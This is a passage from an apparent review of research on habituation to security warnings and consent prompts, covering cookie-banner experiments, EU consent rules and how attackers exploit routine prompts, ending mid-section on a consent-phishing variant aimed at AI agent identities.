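In the first experiment, 24 people lay in an fMRI scanner and answered warnings about the permissions a browser extension requested. They had learned which permissions to refuse and passed a quiz on this. In one condition, they memorized a seven-digit code, answered a warning while keeping the code in mind, and then picked the code from a list. In another, they answered the warning after picking the code. In a third, they had no code to remember. Each person answered 18 warnings in each condition, and the order of the conditions was random.

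People responded wrongly to 22.9% of the warnings when they were holding a code in memory, 8.8% when the warning came after the memory task and 7.4% when there was no code to remember. Delaying the warning therefore removed nearly all the extra errors. The difference of 14 percentage points between the first two conditions is large, but the statistical test overstates the certainty of the result because it treated the 432 responses in each condition as independent, although they came from the same 24 people.

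In the scans, the medial temporal lobe was less active when the warning interrupted the memory task, which may explain the errors. People need this region to recall facts such as which permissions are dangerous. Those with a larger drop in activity, compared with the condition that had no code, tended to make more additional errors. The size of the drop explained about 27% of the differences in additional errors between people.

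For the second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers on a real Chrome message that offers to remove unwanted software. They paid 856 people to watch a 30-second video, summarize it on another website and copy a confirmation code into a payment page. The Chrome message appeared at one of nine moments, chosen at random for each person, and stayed until the person answered it or closed the page.

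| When the message appeared | Share who never responded |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

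At the four moments when the message interrupted people, 80% never responded, compared with 36% at the other five. People responded most often when they had nothing to do but wait. Some of those who saw the message late in the task had little time to answer, and the analysis included an adjustment meant to correct for this. But lack of time cannot explain the whole difference. People in the typing group saw the message ten words into a summary of at least 25 words, so they had to finish writing with it on the screen, and most still ignored it.

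The experiment measured whether people responded to the message, counting any click, including "Dismiss". The researchers chose this measure because some people in a pilot study had dismissed the message on purpose, suspecting it was malware. The results therefore show when people attend to a message, but not when they make the safer choice.

Interruption cannot explain generalization in the Batman experiment, because the security message always came between two pictures, whether people saw it first or after 14 score boxes. But the two effects could add up when a familiar-looking warning appears while someone is typing. Better timing helps only with messages that can wait. A browser can delay an offer to clean up a computer until a video ends, but it has to warn people about a dangerous page before they open it.

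### How many notifications people receive

Research on warnings often relies on old figures for how many notifications people receive. Vance and colleagues cite an average of 26 a day, from a 2014 analysis of 40,191 Android users. That analysis excluded apps that "flood" people with notifications, such as Skype and Viber. *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications* (2014) followed 15 people for a week and counted 63.5 a day, mostly from messaging apps and email.

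Recent counts are higher, but they come from teenagers and students. Common Sense Media's *Teens Are Bombarded with Hundreds of Notifications a Day on Their Smartphones* (2023) reported that more than half of its participants received at least 237 notifications a day. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Objective Smartphone Use and Emotional Processes During Adolescence* found an average of 112 a day, about 70 of them from communication apps, but it had just 20 iPhone users. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, describes a study of 180 university students who received more than 100 a day on average. A hundred or more a day is a reasonable figure for young people, but it may be too high for older adults.

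That student study, *Attention hijacked*, by Hippolyte Fournier and colleagues, also measured how notifications affect attention. Students had to name the colour a word was printed in and ignore the word itself, which might be "blue" in red ink, while notifications popped up on the screen. One group of 60 believed the notifications came from their own phones, another knew they were someone else's, and a third saw only blurred shapes. A notification slowed students for about seven seconds in all three groups, and slowed them most when they thought it was their own. If the laboratory result applied to everyday life, 100 notifications a day would add up to about 12 minutes of slower thinking.

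Students who usually received more notifications were disrupted more, but simple habituation would predict the opposite. One possible reason is that phone notifications sometimes bring welcome news. This would fit the earlier animal experiments, in which rats kept turning towards a light that was followed by food only half the time. A box that reports a finished download offers no such reward, so people have less reason to keep noticing it.

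The number of notifications people receive is a poor measure of how habituated they are to security warnings. A message from a friend looks little like a browser warning, and people can usually keep working without answering it. Someone who receives 200 such messages a day may be less prone to ignore a warning than an office worker who has to click "OK" on 20 grey dialog boxes a day.

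## Consent prompts and the cost of asking too often

Each software company decides for itself which prompts to show a user, and none has to consider how many the others are sending. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011) treats this as an economic problem. Most security techniques rely at some point on a person thinking before acting, and attention is scarce. Every false alarm or needless prompt uses attention that the user might have needed for another prompt, but the company that sent it does not bear the loss. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, as when a factory pollutes a river and harms the towns downstream.

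### Attention as a shared resource

Böhme and Grossklags outline a "lump-of-attention" model, in which many senders draw on the same limited stock of a user's attention. An example with invented numbers shows why the senders would ask too often. Suppose 20 companies each show a person one prompt a day, and she divides her attention evenly among the prompts, so each company gets 5%. If one company starts to show two prompts, its share rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the share of each other company falls to 4.8%. Every company has the same incentive, but once all 20 show two prompts a day, each is back at 5%, and each prompt gets half the attention it had at the start. A company that then returned to one prompt alone would see its share fall to 2.6%.

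Some senders have even less reason to limit how often they ask, because they do not need anyone to read the prompt. A website that profits from tracking its visitors may earn more if they click "Accept" without thinking. A company may also ask mainly to protect itself, so that it can later point out that the customer agreed.

Böhme and Grossklags discuss a Pigovian tax as one remedy. Such a tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others, as a fuel tax can charge drivers for pollution. A company that had to pay for each prompt would drop those worth less to it than the tax. Setting the rate would be hard, because the harm done by one more prompt depends on what the prompt looks like and what else the person sees that day. The tax could also discourage useful warnings. When a browser warning stops someone from typing a password into a fake site, that person benefits, but the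 browser's maker would pay the tax.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research writes in *More is Not the Answer* that there are "no unclaimed pools of user effort to be had", since advertisers, news sites and app makers are all competing for the same few seconds of attention. He cites a suggestion by Beautement and colleagues that people will put only limited effort into complying with security requests and start to work around them once they reach that limit.

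The amount of attention people have for prompts is probably not fixed, however. In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong messages when they stood to lose money, so they must have had some attention to spare. Some prompts also seem to use up more attention than others, since the score boxes in the Batman experiment made people more likely to accept a request that looked like the boxes, but not requests that looked different.

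### When ignoring a warning makes sense

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley had earlier argued that people who reject security advice are usually being reasonable, because following the advice is a greater burden than the attacks are. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours putting things right. That averages six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution, such as reading a prompt, that takes every user longer than a second a day uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

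Herley estimated that users' own direct losses from phishing averaged less than a dollar a year each. He calculated that if everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. Banks also absorbed most fraud losses. US rules limited even a careless customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days.

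The argument depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If an attack caught 10% of users a year, the break-even point would rise to ten seconds a day. The bank guarantees Herley quotes cover withdrawals someone else makes without permission, so they may not help a customer whom a criminal persuades to send the money. At work, the person who saves time often doesn't bear the loss, so skipping a check may be rational for an employee but very expensive for the employer. Herley himself notes that the attack on the master keys of the security company RSA began when an employee clicked a malicious link.

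Warnings have a further problem, which is that most of them are false even when the software is accurate. Suppose 1 site in 10,000 is dangerous, and a browser warns about 99% of dangerous sites but also about 1% of safe ones. Out of a million sites, 100 are dangerous and the browser flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are safe, but the browser flags 9,999 of those as well. Of 10,098 warnings in total, 99 are true, or about 1 in 100. As a formula, the chance that a flagged site is dangerous is

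(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0098

Catching every dangerous site would barely help, since it would add one true warning. Reducing the false alarms makes far more difference:

| Share of safe sites that trigger a warning | False warnings per million sites | True warnings per million sites | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
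| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Even so, a warning that is wrong 99 times in 100 can be worth a brief check. A site that triggers one has a nearly 1% chance of being dangerous, about a hundred times the usual 0.01%. If each visit to a dangerous site led to ten hours of repair, as in Herley's example, the average loss per warning would be almost six minutes, so half a minute of checking would be worthwhile. If only one dangerous visit in ten led to any harm, the average loss would be 35 seconds, and the check would save barely more time than it took. Advice to heed warnings is therefore much more useful than advice to inspect every web address, because it limits the effort to the 1% of sites that the browser has flagged.

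Some warnings in use at the time did not meet even this standard. Browsers show a certificate error when they cannot confirm a site's identity, and as far as Herley could determine, every certificate error that users saw in 2009 was a false alarm. If so, checking them gave users no benefit, and people who learned to click past them were right to do so.

### What people agree to, and why

A security warning usually has a safer answer, so researchers can count mistakes. The right answer to a consent prompt depends on what the person wants, and "yes" may be an honest reply. Researchers therefore test whether details that should not matter, such as the position of a button, change people's answers. If these details do change answers, some people were not expressing a settled preference.

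In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed a consent dialog in 12 variations to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often the more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the long text they must accept before installing a program. Polite requests and button labels that made the decision sound voluntary lowered the rate of agreement, although research in social psychology had found that politeness helps. They concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs blindly.

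The experiment shows that the look of the dialog mattered, even among people who cared enough about privacy to install a tool for it. The explanation is less certain, because nobody measured how many licence agreements each person had seen. People who read a label that made the choice sound voluntary may have refused simply because they learned that they could. The researchers used response times and whether people opened the online help to tell careful answers from automatic ones, but these are indirect signs of thought.

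Most later experiments concern cookies, small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. Some keep a shopper logged in, while others let advertisers follow people from site to site. Since 2009, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before storing or reading such files, unless they are strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, added that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) notes that the share of popular European websites with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect. In its sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018, 86% offered no choice beyond a button to confirm, and 57% used design to steer people towards agreeing.

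Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notice on a German online shop for four months and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. People were most likely to respond to a notice at the bottom left of the screen and least likely to respond to a bar at the top, mainly because the bottom-left notice covered content they wanted to see. A link to the privacy policy made no difference to how many responded. When visitors had to opt in to each purpose, fewer than 0.1% allowed cookies for all purposes, and more people accepted when the boxes were ticked in advance. Few people will do the extra work of ticking every box in order to agree, so the 0.1% figure may understate how many would accept tracking.

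The same reluctance to do extra work explains the effect of hiding the option to refuse. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid US internet users to install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with one of six designs, chosen at random for each site. Where possible, the extension passed the person's choice on to the website, so the decisions had real effects. The 563 people in the main analysis first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

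With a banner that showed every option and pushed neither "accept" nor "reject", people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in their own browsing. Hiding the reject button behind a settings menu cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from a base of 24%, and by 9.4 points in people's own browsing, from a base of 14%. Adding the estimated effects to the rates for the neutral banner gives these results for people's own browsing:

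| Banner design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept" hidden | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Hiding "accept" had the larger effect because more people wanted to click it, but when it was hidden, most of them closed the banner and few looked for the button. Changing the order or colour of the buttons mattered much less. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons as well did not raise it further.

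Closing the banner was the second most common response in everyday browsing. Most US websites treat this as accepting cookies, but in the final survey 52.2% of participants believed it rejected them, and only 21.7% believed it accepted them. So many people who meant to refuse were probably tracked, even though no attacker was involved. The paper's description of its economic model swaps these two percentages, which would distort its estimates of consumer benefit if the calculation did too.

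Some people who accept cookies give the choice some thought. When asked why they had accepted, 38.6% said they trusted the site and 17.6% said they wanted it to work properly, while 21.9% said accepting was easier. Participants were also less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites than in online shops, so they paid at least some attention to the type of site.

Wording can matter as well as layout. Apple requires iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps, in a prompt that discourages sharing. Farronato and colleagues cite an industry figure of about 44% agreement in 2024. They suggest that people may also regard phone data, such as location, as more sensitive. Deciding on an app permission also differs from responding to a cookie banner, so the gap between 44% and 61% does not measure the effect of the wording.

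Earlier studies of cookie banners had conflicting results. One with 40 US students found that hiding the reject button cut refusals from 45% to 23%, while another with 228 UK users found no significant difference. France's data protection authority, CNIL, therefore wanted evidence it could use in its rulings. For *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested six banners on 3,947 people in France. The comparison banner followed CNIL's recommendation, with identical buttons for accepting and declining. Highlighting the decline button had a substantial effect, unlike in earlier research, and two new designs based on behavioural science had the largest effects.

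The study's most important finding about habits is that the design participants had seen earlier still influenced their choices when they later saw neutral banners. Farronato and colleagues had looked for such carry-over in a pilot and found none, so they showed each person all six designs. If earlier banners do influence later choices, this mixing would reduce the measured differences between designs, and the true effect of hiding a button may be larger than the table shows.

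### The time banners take

During their own browsing, people took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with a neutral banner. Farronato and colleagues multiplied this by 53, the average number of different sites a participant visited each week, to get about six and a half minutes a week. That adds up to more than five and a half hours per person over a year. At the average US wage of $36 an hour, the weekly time is worth about $4.

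This rough cost estimate assumes that every site has a banner, but in the experiment banners appeared on 42% of the sites people visited. The time was measured from when the banner appeared until the person's final click, so it may include time spent looking at the page behind it. A few seconds of someone's evening also may not be worth what they would earn at work in that time. Still, the total of six and a half minutes a week, or about 56 seconds a day, is large compared with Herley's break-even point of one second a day.

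The time spent also illustrates the externality that Böhme and Grossklags described. Each website takes only seven seconds, so its owner has little reason to worry about the delay, but the visitor spends that time on all 53 websites.

### Is consent fatigue real?

Consent fatigue is the claim that frequent requests for consent lead people to agree without considering them. It has become an argument for changing the law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission wants to "limit consent fatigue". Utz and colleagues open their paper by stating that cookie notices have made people fatigued, but their experiments varied the notice, not how often people saw one.

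Farronato and colleagues varied how often people saw consent banners during the week of ordinary browsing. One group saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other at most once every 60 minutes, so banners appeared on 53% of the sites the first group visited and 30% of those the second group visited. The study found no clear evidence that asking more often made people give in. The first group's acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance, and the differences in rejecting and closing were even smaller.

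That result counts against the strong claim that a moderate increase in banners quickly changes what people choose. Farronato and colleagues say their estimates are precise and rule out effects above 7%, but the standard error they report for acceptance gives a 95% interval from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher. In the same week of browsing, hiding the reject button raised acceptance by only 5 points, so the experiment could have missed an equally large effect of frequency.

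The two groups' experiences were also quite similar. Both started the week having just answered about 20 banners in a row on the assigned sites, and the median participant saw 15 more that week. The researchers caution that the gap between 30% and 53% of sites may be too small to show a difference, and that comparing 30% with 100% might give a different result.

Habits formed over years are an even bigger limitation. Someone who has dismissed thousands of dialogs before a study is unlikely to change because she sees a few more or fewer in one week. Both groups in the experiment already had such habits, so if those habits were fully formed, one would expect no difference between the groups. The participants lived in the United States, where most people see fewer cookie banners than Europeans do, but they had presumably clicked through plenty of licence agreements and app permissions.

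Choices are also an incomplete measure of attention. A person who reads the first banner, accepts it and then accepts every later one without looking would have the same acceptance rate throughout. The frequency comparison measured only what people chose, not whether those who saw more banners spent less time on each.

Over the week, the share of banners that people closed without choosing rose by nearly two percentage points a day, while the shares they accepted and rejected each fell by almost one. Farronato and colleagues think participants were probably losing interest in the study. When the researchers compared each person's behaviour at different points, the change followed the number of sites visited more closely than the number of days. For every ten additional sites, the share closed rose by 2.3 points and the share accepted fell by 2.0.

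This pattern looks like an effect of repetition, though the researchers did not control how many sites people visited. People became less likely to click "accept" and more likely to avoid the question, which is not quite what consent fatigue predicts. On a website that treats closing the prompt as consent, avoiding the question has the same result as agreeing. Whether tired users give more consent may therefore depend more on the website's default than on what they decide.

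The best evidence for some kind of learned consent comes from other studies. Böhme and Köpsell found that people agreed more often to dialogs that looked like licence agreements, and Bielova and colleagues found that one banner affected how people answered the next. In the app store experiment, adherence fell further when the warning always looked the same, which points to habituation more than to general fatigue. "Consent fatigue" may be a misleading name for a mixture of habituation, habit and a reasonable wish to save time. This matters for security because an attacker can exploit a habit of accepting familiar-looking prompts even when the person is well rested.

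A better test would be to hide all cookie banners from some people for several months, bring the banners back, and then compare how long those people and everyone else look at them. Browser extensions that hide cookie banners have existed for years, so the technical part would not be hard.

### Replacing banners with one browser setting

If consent prompts are a burden mainly because they are repeated, the obvious remedy is to ask once. A person would set a preference in the browser, which would send it to every website automatically. Farronato and colleagues estimated that this would be worth $3.70 more per user per week than the best banner, almost entirely because it would save time. In their survey, 62.4% of participants preferred such a tool to answering each site separately. One setting cannot reflect different levels of trust in different sites, but the estimates suggest that even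 people whose preferences varied would gain overall.

An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites did not respect it. A new signal would probably need a law that obliges websites to obey it. The European Commission proposed such a law on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data and cybersecurity. According to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a new Article 88a would move the rules on cookies into the GDPR, and Article 88b would cover automated, machine-readable ways to consent or refuse. The advertising trade site PPC Land explained that websites would have had to respect these signals once technical standards were available.

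The EU's member states have rejected that part of the plan. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreed text deletes both articles and includes two other measures meant to reduce the number of banners. Websites would not need consent for six listed purposes, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading. After a refusal, they would also have to wait at least four months before asking again.

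Consumer and privacy groups had fought to keep the browser signal. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, called it one of the few measures in the package that would really simplify things for consumers. The privacy group noyb predicted that dropping it would mean "billions of clicks per year" for Europeans. In September, 19 organisations behind the "Kill the cookie banner" campaign sent EU lawmakers an open letter supporting the signal, Euractiv reported in *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

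None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the member states, and it could try to restore the signal. Cornelißen (2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, expects the Parliament to decide in February 2027. Until a final text takes effect, the existing consent rules still apply. In France, for example, recent rulings require banners to offer a way to refuse on the first screen.

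No federal privacy law in the United States requires websites to ask for consent to cookies, so people there see fewer banners. Farronato and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already built a browser-level mechanism, and that the California Privacy Rights Act supported the approach.

The member states' four-month wait would limit how often a site can ask for someone's attention, whereas Böhme and Grossklags had suggested a tax on it. A site that someone visits every day and always refuses could ask her three times a year. If she regularly used 53 such sites, she would still see up to 159 banners a year, which would take her about 19 minutes at 7.34 seconds each. Every new site could also ask her on her first visit. The wait applies only after a refusal, so it would at least stop websites from repeating the question until people give in.

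## Attacks that imitate or repeat routine prompts

Attackers can also repeat a request until people give in, or disguise a dangerous request as one people answer every day. Four common attacks do this with login approvals, "prove you're human" tests, apps' requests for account access, and browser notifications.

In all but the second attack, the prompt is usually genuine and only the reason for it is false. It comes from the person's own login app, from Microsoft or Google, or from the browser, so checking its design or web address reveals nothing wrong. In theory, this should make habituation very useful to an attacker. People in the Batman experiment more often accepted a request that resembled the harmless score box, and in these attacks the dangerous prompt can look identical to the harmless ones. But incident reports show that people said yes, and rarely whether they had stopped noticing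 the prompt, wanted an interruption to end, or read every word and believed it.

### Repeated login requests

Many employers use multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. This is often a prompt on the user's phone with an "Approve" button. Someone who logs in every working day may tap it more than 200 times a year, nearly always just after typing a password.

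An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the same prompt by trying to log in, and can keep trying. The account's owner sees a real request from the real app while doing something else. Approving it takes one tap and gives the attacker the same access as the owner. Security companies call this attack "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing".

An unexpected second request can result from a failed login rather than an attack. *DuoLungo* (2026) followed 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, who used the login app Duo during the 2024–25 academic year. Phone approval added nearly eight seconds to a login, and 4.35% of authentications failed because the user did not complete the Duo step. At that rate, a person who logs in once every working day would have about ten failures a year, each likely to lead to another request.

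The best-known case is the breach of the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on a criminal market after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools, posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel, and downloaded some internal messages and invoice data. Someone claiming to be the attacker said that they had sent requests for more than an hour, then contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as Uber's IT department, and said that accepting would stop the requests.

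Habituation explains this case poorly, because a person who approves out of habit would be most likely to approve the first request, and the contractor held out for a while. The word "fatigue" is also doubtful, since the contractor may just have wanted the phone to be quiet or have believed the message from "IT".

Attackers now use email to create the same kind of nuisance and then offer to end it, as in the WhatsApp message to Uber's contractor. Microsoft (2025) describes "email bombing", in which an attacker signs a target up for so many newsletters and services that hundreds or thousands of messages arrive. At first, attackers used this mainly to hide important alerts, such as login requests or password reset notices. During 2025, they also began using it as a pretext for contacting the target. The attacker gets in touch by phone or on Microsoft Teams, poses as IT support and offers to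 fix the flood, then guides the person through installing software that gives the attacker remote control.

An attacker who times a login well can avoid sending repeated requests. If the attacker logs in at the same moment as the user, two requests arrive together, and the user expects to approve one. *Broken Access* (2026), which examines login methods for people who use screen readers, cites a 2021 paper by Jubur and colleagues on bypassing phone approvals with "human-indistinguishable notifications". Even a careful person could approve the attacker's request, so a high approval rate would not by itself be evidence of habituation.

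*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) covers messages that report a login and need no approval. More than 95% of participants expected services to send them, but over 90% did not want one at every login, and 15% explicitly expressed fatigue. The researchers think the most likely cause of this fatigue is that people get messages when there is no real risk and learn to see all of them as unimportant. That fits the laboratory work on habituation, but complaints about the number of messages do not show how closely people read them.

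Attacks on MFA are rare compared with password guessing. Microsoft classed more than 97% of the identity attacks it detected from April to June 2025 as guessing, and 0.0033% as attacks on MFA. Guessing accounts for most of the total because a program can make millions of attempts, nearly all of which fail. Of the attacks that did not involve guessing, only about 1 in 850 targeted MFA, while about 85% used malware to steal login tokens.

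Microsoft's category may include other ways of defeating MFA, so repeated requests may be even rarer than that figure indicates. But some successful attacks may never have raised an alert, because a login that the real user has approved looks much like any other.

### The arithmetic of asking again

Microsoft wrote in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Suppose that every later request also has a 1% chance, whatever happened before. The chance that one person refuses 50 requests is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 0.605. The attacker therefore gets in about 39% of the time:

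1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Sending one request to each of 1,000 people would yield 10 approvals on average, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 23,000. If the attacker instead sent 50 requests to each of 20 people, that would capture about 8 accounts, because a second approval from the same person adds nothing. Spreading requests widely therefore captures slightly more accounts and is less likely to annoy anyone into calling the help desk, but it requires 1,000 stolen passwords. An attacker with only one password can only send repeated requests to the same person.

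The 39% figure depends on responses being independent, meaning that past refusals don't help predict what the person will do next. This is doubtful because people differ, so someone who has refused 20 requests is probably more careful than average. Repeated requests also affect the person, who may become suspicious and stop answering, or get tired of them and give in. The table compares hypothetical cases, all with an average chance of 1% that a person approves the first request.

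| How people respond | Chance that 50 requests to one person succeed | Average approvals from one request to each of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has an independent 1% chance | 39% | 10 |
| 2% of people approve half of all requests, and the rest never approve | 2% | 10 |
| The chance starts at 1% and halves after each refusal | 2% | 10 |
| The chance starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each refusal | 83% | 10 |

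The estimate for 1,000 people is the same in every row, because it depends only on how people answer the first request. The estimate for 50 requests to one person ranges from 2% to 83%, so we can infer very little about how well repetition works from a first-try rate of 1%.

The case of Uber's contractor resembles the last row, but breaches become well known because the attacker got in. Reports rarely cover an employee who refused 50 requests and changed the password. To choose between the rows, researchers would need to know how many people received a tenth or a twentieth request and how many of them approved it.

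### Fake checks and error pages

Websites often use a test called a CAPTCHA, which asks visitors to prove they are human by ticking a box or picking out pictures of traffic lights. People pass it to reach the page behind it and have little reason to read it closely. Computer users also get used to following a few steps to clear an error.

The ClickFix attack imitates these routines. The person sees a fake check, error message or support page, with short instructions for completing the check or fixing the fault. Following them, the person copies a command and runs it in a part of Windows meant for starting programs, so it runs as if the computer's owner had chosen to start a program. The command then fetches malware, which may steal saved passwords or give the attacker remote control. Microsoft notes that the malware often loads directly into memory and leaves no file for traditional security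 tools to find.

The use of ClickFix surged from November 2024. Over the following months it became the most common way in that Microsoft's Defender Experts, a team that watches customers' systems for attacks, reported in its notifications to them:

| Way in | Share of attacks in Defender Experts notifications, 2025 report |
|---|---|
| ClickFix | 47% |
| Phishing | 35% |
| Password guessing across many accounts | 10% |
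| Compromised or misleading websites | 7% |
| Software vulnerability | 1% |

The 47% is a share of the attacks this team reported, so it doesn't measure what proportion of people who saw a fake check ran its command. It also depends heavily on which attacks the team sees. Microsoft's Incident Response team, which investigates breaches, traced only 28% of them to phishing and social engineering of every kind, 18% to unpatched web systems and 12% to exposed remote services. The figures probably differ because the first team catches many attacks early, while organisations call in Incident Response after serious damage.

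Newer reports confirm that the method is still in use but add little about its success rate. Microsoft (2026) lists ClickFix-style social engineering among the techniques that "remain effective". Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) found that "CAPTCHA-gated" phishing, in which visitors must pass a human test before the phishing page appears, recovered between July and September 2026. Unlike ClickFix, it runs no command on the computer, but it also relies on people treating such tests as a normal part of browsing.

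ClickFix does not fit well with the idea that people are caught by automatic clicking. The trick takes several deliberate steps, including running a command, which most office workers seldom do. In the experiments on warnings, an unfamiliar action such as swiping seemed to make people pay more attention. In ClickFix, the unfamiliar action carries out the attack, and victims have to read the instructions to follow them. Habit may explain why victims don't question the check when it first appears, but their willingness to follow instructions from an apparently official page better explains why they carry out the steps.

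### Browser notifications

News sites, shops and forums often ask visitors for permission to send browser notifications. Many people answer quickly to get rid of the request. Once someone clicks "Allow", the site can send them notifications at any time, even after they close the page.

An attacker whose website can send notifications can reach a person later without knowing their email address or phone number. The notifications can advertise a scam, link to a phishing page or imitate an app. In tests on Android phones, *Knock-Knock* (2018) showed that a malicious website could send a notification with the icon of a popular app. The notification might still name the browser in small text, but the researchers expected the icon and message to fool many users. Someone used to tapping a messaging app's icon might not look for the browser's name.

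*Master of Web Puppets* (2018) describes a less visible use of the notification permission, in which it helps an attacker keep a program running in the background of many people's browsers and use their computers for the attacker's own work. The researchers cited earlier findings that 12% of users allow notifications when asked. They considered this rate enough to sustain a large network, since a page with 100,000 visitors would recruit 12,000 computers. They noted that attackers could raise the rate by offering prizes or showing their own pop-up first.

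The 12% figure covers notification requests in general, so it does not measure how many people would accept one from a suspicious site. It is also far below the 61% who accepted all cookies on a neutral banner in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues. Allowing and blocking notifications each take one click, and most people refused. People therefore do not accept every routine prompt, and their learned response can differ between kinds of request.

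*Measuring Abuse in Web Push Advertising* (2020) examines the notifications that arrive after people agree to receive them. A program collected 21,541 notifications from thousands of websites, and ad blockers and filters for malicious web addresses were "remarkably ineffective" against the malicious advertisements among them. Because the program accepted notifications automatically, the study is evidence of what attackers send and how well filters work, but not of how people respond. All these figures are at least six years old, and browsers have since made many notification requests less prominent.

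### Apps that ask for access to an account

When someone connects a calendar app to a Google or Microsoft account, a page lists the permissions the app requests, with a button to allow them. The system behind this, OAuth, lets the app use the account without receiving the password. Instead, the account provider gives the app a token, a digital pass that works until someone cancels it.

In consent phishing, the app requesting permission belongs to an attacker. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public warning of 1 September, describes attacks since late 2025 on prominent people and their families and acquaintances. The attackers often posed as officials, journalists or event organisers and sent a link to a shared document or an invitation. The link led to the provider's genuine login and permission pages. The app's name might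 suggest a storage service or an identity check.

If the person clicks "Allow", the attacker can read and send email, open files and act in the person's name, depending on what the app asked for. MFA does not stop this, because the real user has already passed it. Changing the password does not help either, because the token keeps working until the user removes the app in the account's security settings.

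People may approve an attacker's app out of the blind acceptance that Böhme and Köpsell blamed on licence agreements, although their study looked at a privacy tool's own request. In the FBI's cases, the target has also just had a message from someone who seems important and is waiting for a reply. The FBI's warning gives no success rate. Even a person who reads the permissions carefully may approve them, because a document-sharing app plausibly needs to open documents.

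In Microsoft's figures for April to June 2025, consent phishing made up 0.0005% of identity attacks, or 5 in every million. Excluding password guesses, the share was about 1 in 5,600. These figures count attacks and don't measure harm, and attackers who target a few prominent people will never add much to the count.

Device code phishing also sends people to a genuine login page. The attacker starts a login and persuades the target to enter the resulting code on that page, much as people do when they connect a television to a streaming account. Of the cases Microsoft saw in one year, 93% came in the second half, which suggests rapid adoption. Attackers can even use better security as a pretext. Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026), in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise*, describe attackers who used the theme of passkeys, a replacement for passwords,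 to get into accounts and reach email and stored files.

Microsoft has made consent phishing harder by limiting what ordinary employees can approve. The monitoring software company Datadog reviewed changes from July and October 2025 and concluded that two openings remained. Employees could still grant some permissions to apps inside their own organisation, and certain administrators could approve any permissions for any app. Datadog also showed that an attacker could present the consent request through a chatbot built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, on a page that had a real Microsoft address and looked much like Microsoft's own AI assistant.

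### BluePhishing, a request to approve an AI agent

In November 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a version of consent phishing aimed at organisations that use AI agents. Entra, Microsoft's system for managing work accounts, can now give an agent its own identity so the agent can log in and use company data. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) warns that these identities closely resemble the older system for apps and can be abused in many of the same ways.

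An organisation creates agent identities from a blueprint, a template that sets what the agents may do. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) had warned in June that anyone who can add a login credential to a blueprint can reach every agent made from it, including those in other organisations. In BluePhishing, the attacker gets a blueprint they already control into the victim's organisation.

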